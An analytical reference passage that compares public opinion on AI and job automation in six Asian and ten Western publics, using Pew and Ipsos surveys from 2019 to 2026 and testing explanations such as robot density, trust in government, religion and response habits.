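This section compares six Asian publics (India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) with ten Western ones (Australia, Canada, the United States and seven in western Europe). On AI, the median share answering "good" was 66.5% in the Asian publics and 47.5% in the Western ones, a gap of 19 percentage points. On automation, the medians were 61.5% and 44%. These medians and the correlations below are this reference's calculations from Pew Research Center's published percentages.

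The publics within each group also differed widely. On automation, the share answering "good" ranged from 45% in Malaysia to 68% in Japan among Asian publics, and from 35% in France to 66% in Sweden among Western ones. The 31-point range among Western publics was nearly twice the gap between the Asian and Western medians.

### The exceptions

On AI, five of the six Asian publics, all but Malaysia, ranked above all ten Western ones. The smallest gap was only 5 points, between Japan and both Spain and Sweden.

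Sweden had the second-highest approval of job automation among the 20 publics, 2 points below Japan, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Poland, Russia and the Czech Republic, which a comparison of Asia with the West leaves out, also clearly approved.

In India, 47% called job automation "good", almost the same as the overall median of 48%, but only 27% called it "bad", compared with a median of 42%. The other 26% volunteered "both" or "neither", or gave no opinion. India's 20-point margin of "good" over "bad" was larger than that of any Western public except Sweden. Indians were less positive about automation than the Japanese or Taiwanese, but they weren't as divided as Americans or Australians.

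Malaysia is a clearer exception, with net balances close to Australia's on both questions.

### Robots and technology policy

In a December 2020 article, Pew linked the Asian results to the region's progress in robotics and AI. It mentioned the large number of factory robots in South Korea and Singapore, Japan's long history of making robots, and Singapore's plan to become a "smart nation".

Factory robots are usually measured by robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Race* (2021), Singapore had 918 in 2019 and South Korea 868, far more than anywhere else, and both publics were very favourable. Japan (364) and Germany (346) had almost the same density, but 68% of Japanese called automation good, compared with 48% of Germans. Taiwan ranked only one place above the United States, yet its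 approval of automation was 21 points higher. India wasn't in the top ten for robot density, though its approval of AI was among the highest.

Spain and France had similar robot densities in 2020, at 203 and 194 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density nearly Doubled globally* (2021). Similar shares of people in the two countries called job automation good (37% and 35%), but the shares who said the same of AI differed by 23 points.

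Most people never go inside a car plant, so robot density may be a poor measure of what Pew had in mind. People might approve of automation because they think their own economy is good at technology, whether or not they have seen a robot. Pew's survey allows a rough test, because it asked people to compare their society's technological achievements with those of other nations. In South Korea, 69% rated their society's achievements above average or the best in the world, as did 68% in Japan and 58% in Sweden. The share was 38% in Malaysia, 25% in both Italy and Spain, and 10% in Brazil.

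Across the 20 publics, the share rating their country's technology highly has a fairly strong correlation, 0.68, with the share calling automation good. This relationship fits Sweden and Malaysia, two of the exceptions to the contrast between Asian and Western publics. It doesn't fit the United States, where 63% rated their country's technology highly but only 41% approved of automation. The correlation with approval of AI is weaker, at 0.38. Liking robots could also make people readier to admire their own country's engineering, rather than the reverse.

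The effect of government policy is harder to test. Rice and Wu note that most industrial countries already have at least an initial national AI strategy, so having one can't explain why Singaporeans and Germans answered differently. The difference might depend on how hard each government had promoted AI to its own public before 2019, but Pew didn't measure that.

### Trust in government

Approval of AI does not consistently rise with trust in government, even though people who trust their government might expect it to keep new technology under control. Pew Research Center found that 45% of South Koreans and 44% of Americans trusted their national government a lot or some, but 69% of South Koreans and 47% of Americans called AI good. Italians had the least trust of any public surveyed, at 20%, and 57% of them called AI good. In the Netherlands, 60% trusted the government and 48% called AI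 good.

Across all 20 publics, the correlation between trust in government and approval of AI is 0.39. It falls to 0.02 without India and Singapore, where at least 80% trusted the government.

This is consistent with Rice and Wu's finding that, within the same place, more trusting people were usually more favourable to AI. Trust can help explain differences of opinion among Canadians even if it doesn't explain why Canadians and Taiwanese differ.

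### Religion and culture

Another explanation is that Asian cultures make people more comfortable with machines. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) argues that Buddhism and Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, kept alive a form of animism, the belief that spirits inhabit non-human things. In this view, a robot can be part of the natural world. Christianity and later Western philosophy put humans above everything else, so an intelligent machine is an outsider and possibly a rival. Popular culture may reinforce the difference. Japanese children grow up with Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a family, while Western audiences have *The Terminator*, a film about a killer robot.

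There is some evidence for this in Japan. *Religion-Related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,781 people in Japan and the United States. Japanese participants showed more moral concern for robots than Americans did, especially those with more animistic beliefs. But caring about how people treat a robot is very different from thinking that robots should take over jobs.

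Other comparisons are less clear. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (2023) reports that Japanese participants stated more positive views of robots than Dutch participants did, but indirect tests, which try to detect attitudes that people don't report, showed no evidence of a difference. Yam and colleagues themselves cite research in which Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots, and they acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they propose are untested.

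Animism also fits Pew's results poorly outside Japan. If it makes people comfortable with robots, it should raise approval of automation at least as much as approval of AI. Japan is the only Asian public where more people approved of automation than of AI, and the gap was only 3 points. In India, approval of automation was 20 points lower than approval of AI. Rice and Wu mention a suggestion that Hindus may worry less about AI because of beliefs such as reincarnation, but that doesn't explain why Indians approved of automation so much less.

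Singapore had the highest approval of AI but has no Shinto tradition. Sweden was among the most favourable publics on both questions, despite the Christian heritage that is supposed to make people wary. The religious explanation could still account for Malaysia, where most people are Muslim, because Islam also gives humans a special place in creation, but this would not explain the results in Sweden or Spain.

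Yam and colleagues also suggest that Asians meet more robots in daily life, partly because Asia has a higher robot density than Europe. The difference was small in 2020, with 134 robots per 10,000 workers in Asia and Australia and 123 in Europe, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The federation's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* reports a higher density in the European Union (231) than in Asia (131).

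Factory robots are again an imperfect measure of familiarity with AI, because people may also encounter it through chatbots or household devices. Folk, Wu and Heine found that East Asians were more open than Westerners to chatbots as companions. Familiarity did not fully account for the difference, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. However, the study's participants responded to imagined situations and came from only a few cultural groups.

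### A habit of answering "good"

The contrast could be partly an illusion if people in Asia are more inclined to give interviewers favourable answers on any subject. Other questions in the same survey help check this. The table shows the median share in each group who chose the favourable answer.

| Question | Asian publics (%) | Western publics (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has mostly been good | 66.5 | 47.5 | +19 |
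| Job automation has mostly been good | 61.5 | 44 | +17.5 |
| The space programme has mostly been good | 79.5 | 68 | +11.5 |
| Science has had a mostly positive effect | 52 | 47.5 | +4.5 |
| Government research spending is worthwhile | 83 | 82 | +1 |
| Childhood vaccines have high health benefits | 55.5 | 71.5 | −16 |

Asian publics' approval varied by subject. They were much less likely than Western publics to rate the benefits of vaccines as high, and about equally likely to think research spending worthwhile. In Malaysia, 83% called the country's space programme good, while 45% said the same of automation. The table also shows that Asian and Western publics differed little in their opinion of science in general, which is evidence against the idea that Asian publics liked AI because they thought better of science.

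The space question raises the most doubt about the contrast, because it used the same "good thing or bad thing" wording as the questions on AI and automation. Asian publics were more favourable than Western ones on space too, by 11.5 points. If that whole difference came from a habit of answering "good" to such questions, the habit could account for more than half of the gap on AI.

Some of the 19-point gap between Asian and Western publics on AI may come from how people respond to the wording, but probably not all of it. The contrast in their views of space programmes may have other causes. Interviewers in the European Union asked about the European Space Agency, and 27% of Swedes and 16% of Spaniards had no opinion, which lowers the Western median. Asian respondents may also have had good reasons to like their own space programmes.

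### The contrast in 2025

The later surveys discussed here can show whether the same countries still stand out, but not how much opinion has changed, because none of them repeats Pew's 2019–20 questions word for word.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives each country's results from Pew's spring 2025 survey, which asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, or felt both equally. Fifteen of the 25 countries were also in the 2019–20 survey.

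| Country | AI "good", 2019–20 (%) | More concerned, 2025 (%) | Equally both, 2025 (%) | More excited, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 69 | 16 | 61 | 22 |
| India | 67 | 19 | 39 | 16 |
| Japan | 65 | 28 | 55 | 16 |
| Germany | 47 | 29 | 53 | 17 |
| Sweden | 60 | 31 | 45 | 22 |
| Netherlands | 48 | 34 | 48 | 16 |
| France | 37 | 35 | 49 | 15 |
| Poland | 38 | 37 | 42 | 15 |
| Spain | 60 | 39 | 38 | 19 |
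| United Kingdom | 46 | 39 | 46 | 13 |
| Canada | 46 | 45 | 45 | 9 |
| Brazil | 53 | 48 | 37 | 10 |
| Australia | 49 | 49 | 38 | 13 |
| Italy | 57 | 50 | 37 | 12 |
| United States | 47 | 50 | 38 | 10 |

The three Asian countries had the lowest shares of people who were mainly concerned. But Japan was only 1 point below Germany, where opinion on AI had been evenly split in the earlier survey. India's 19% is low partly because 26% of Indians gave none of the three answers. Among those who answered, about 26% were mainly concerned, close to the German and Japanese figures. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI.

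South Korea is the only one of the three countries that clearly differs, and its people weren't especially enthusiastic. There, 22% were mainly excited, the same share as in Sweden, while 61% were equally excited and concerned. Indonesia, which Pew had not included in its 2019–20 survey, had about the same level of concern as Sweden (32% and 31%).

Across the 15 countries, the share of people who called AI good in 2019–20 has a correlation of −0.51 with the share who were mainly concerned about it in 2025, so countries that had been more favourable tended to be less concerned later. Without India, Japan and South Korea, the correlation is +0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 12 countries. Italy was one of the most favourable Western publics in 2019–20 but was level with the United States as the most concerned in 2025, when France, previously the least favourable of all, was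 in the middle.

The correlation with being mainly excited holds up slightly better without the three Asian countries, falling from 0.50 to 0.33. So from the earlier survey we could predict that people in these Asian countries would probably still be more relaxed in 2025, but we could predict very little about which Western countries would worry most.

These comparisons mix different questions, and the interview methods also changed. Pew telephoned people in the United States and Australia in 2019–20 but later used panels that answered mostly or entirely online. People may admit to worries more readily online than to an interviewer, which could be one reason both countries are near the bottom of the table.

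### Excitement and jobs in 2026

The polling company Ipsos (2026) found much more excitement in its *AI Monitor* than Pew did, with 74% of South Koreans excited about AI. This is probably mainly because Pew made people choose which feeling was stronger, whereas Ipsos counted excitement and nervousness separately. In India, 79% were excited and 63% nervous, so at least 42% were both.

Ipsos relies largely on online samples. That matters little in South Korea, where nearly everyone uses the internet. In countries where fewer people do, online respondents tend to be more urban, educated and well-off than the population as a whole, and such people usually view AI more favorably. Ipsos found that 71% of its respondents in Malaysia were excited about AI, but this doesn't show that Malaysians are no longer divided, as they were in Pew's phone survey.

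Even so, attitudes differ clearly within Asia. In Singapore, which had the highest approval of AI in 2019–20, almost as many people were nervous (58%) as excited (61%) in 2026. The Japanese were both less excited and less nervous than people in most of the other Asian countries. Australians were far more nervous (67%) than excited (36%).

Publics that were excited about AI also weren't always optimistic about its effect on work. According to Ipsos, only 14% of South Koreans expected AI to improve the job market, and 55% expected it to make the job market worse. In Pew's 2019–20 survey, 62% of South Koreans had said that using robots to automate jobs had mostly been good for society. They may have changed their minds, or they may think that robots helped in the past but AI will be different.

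Americans are pessimistic about both AI and its effect on jobs. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more jobs. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026).

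Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) includes the nearest recent equivalent to the original AI question, from a survey in February. When asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% of Americans expected it to be positive, 40% negative and 31% equal amounts of both, while 13% weren't sure. In 2019–20, interviewers asked about AI's effects so far and didn't offer a middle answer, and 47% called AI good and 44% bad. A middle answer would be expected to draw people from both sides, but the favourable share is 31 points lower and the unfavourable share only 4. Either Americans have become more negative about AI, or they were always more worried about its future effects than its effects so far.
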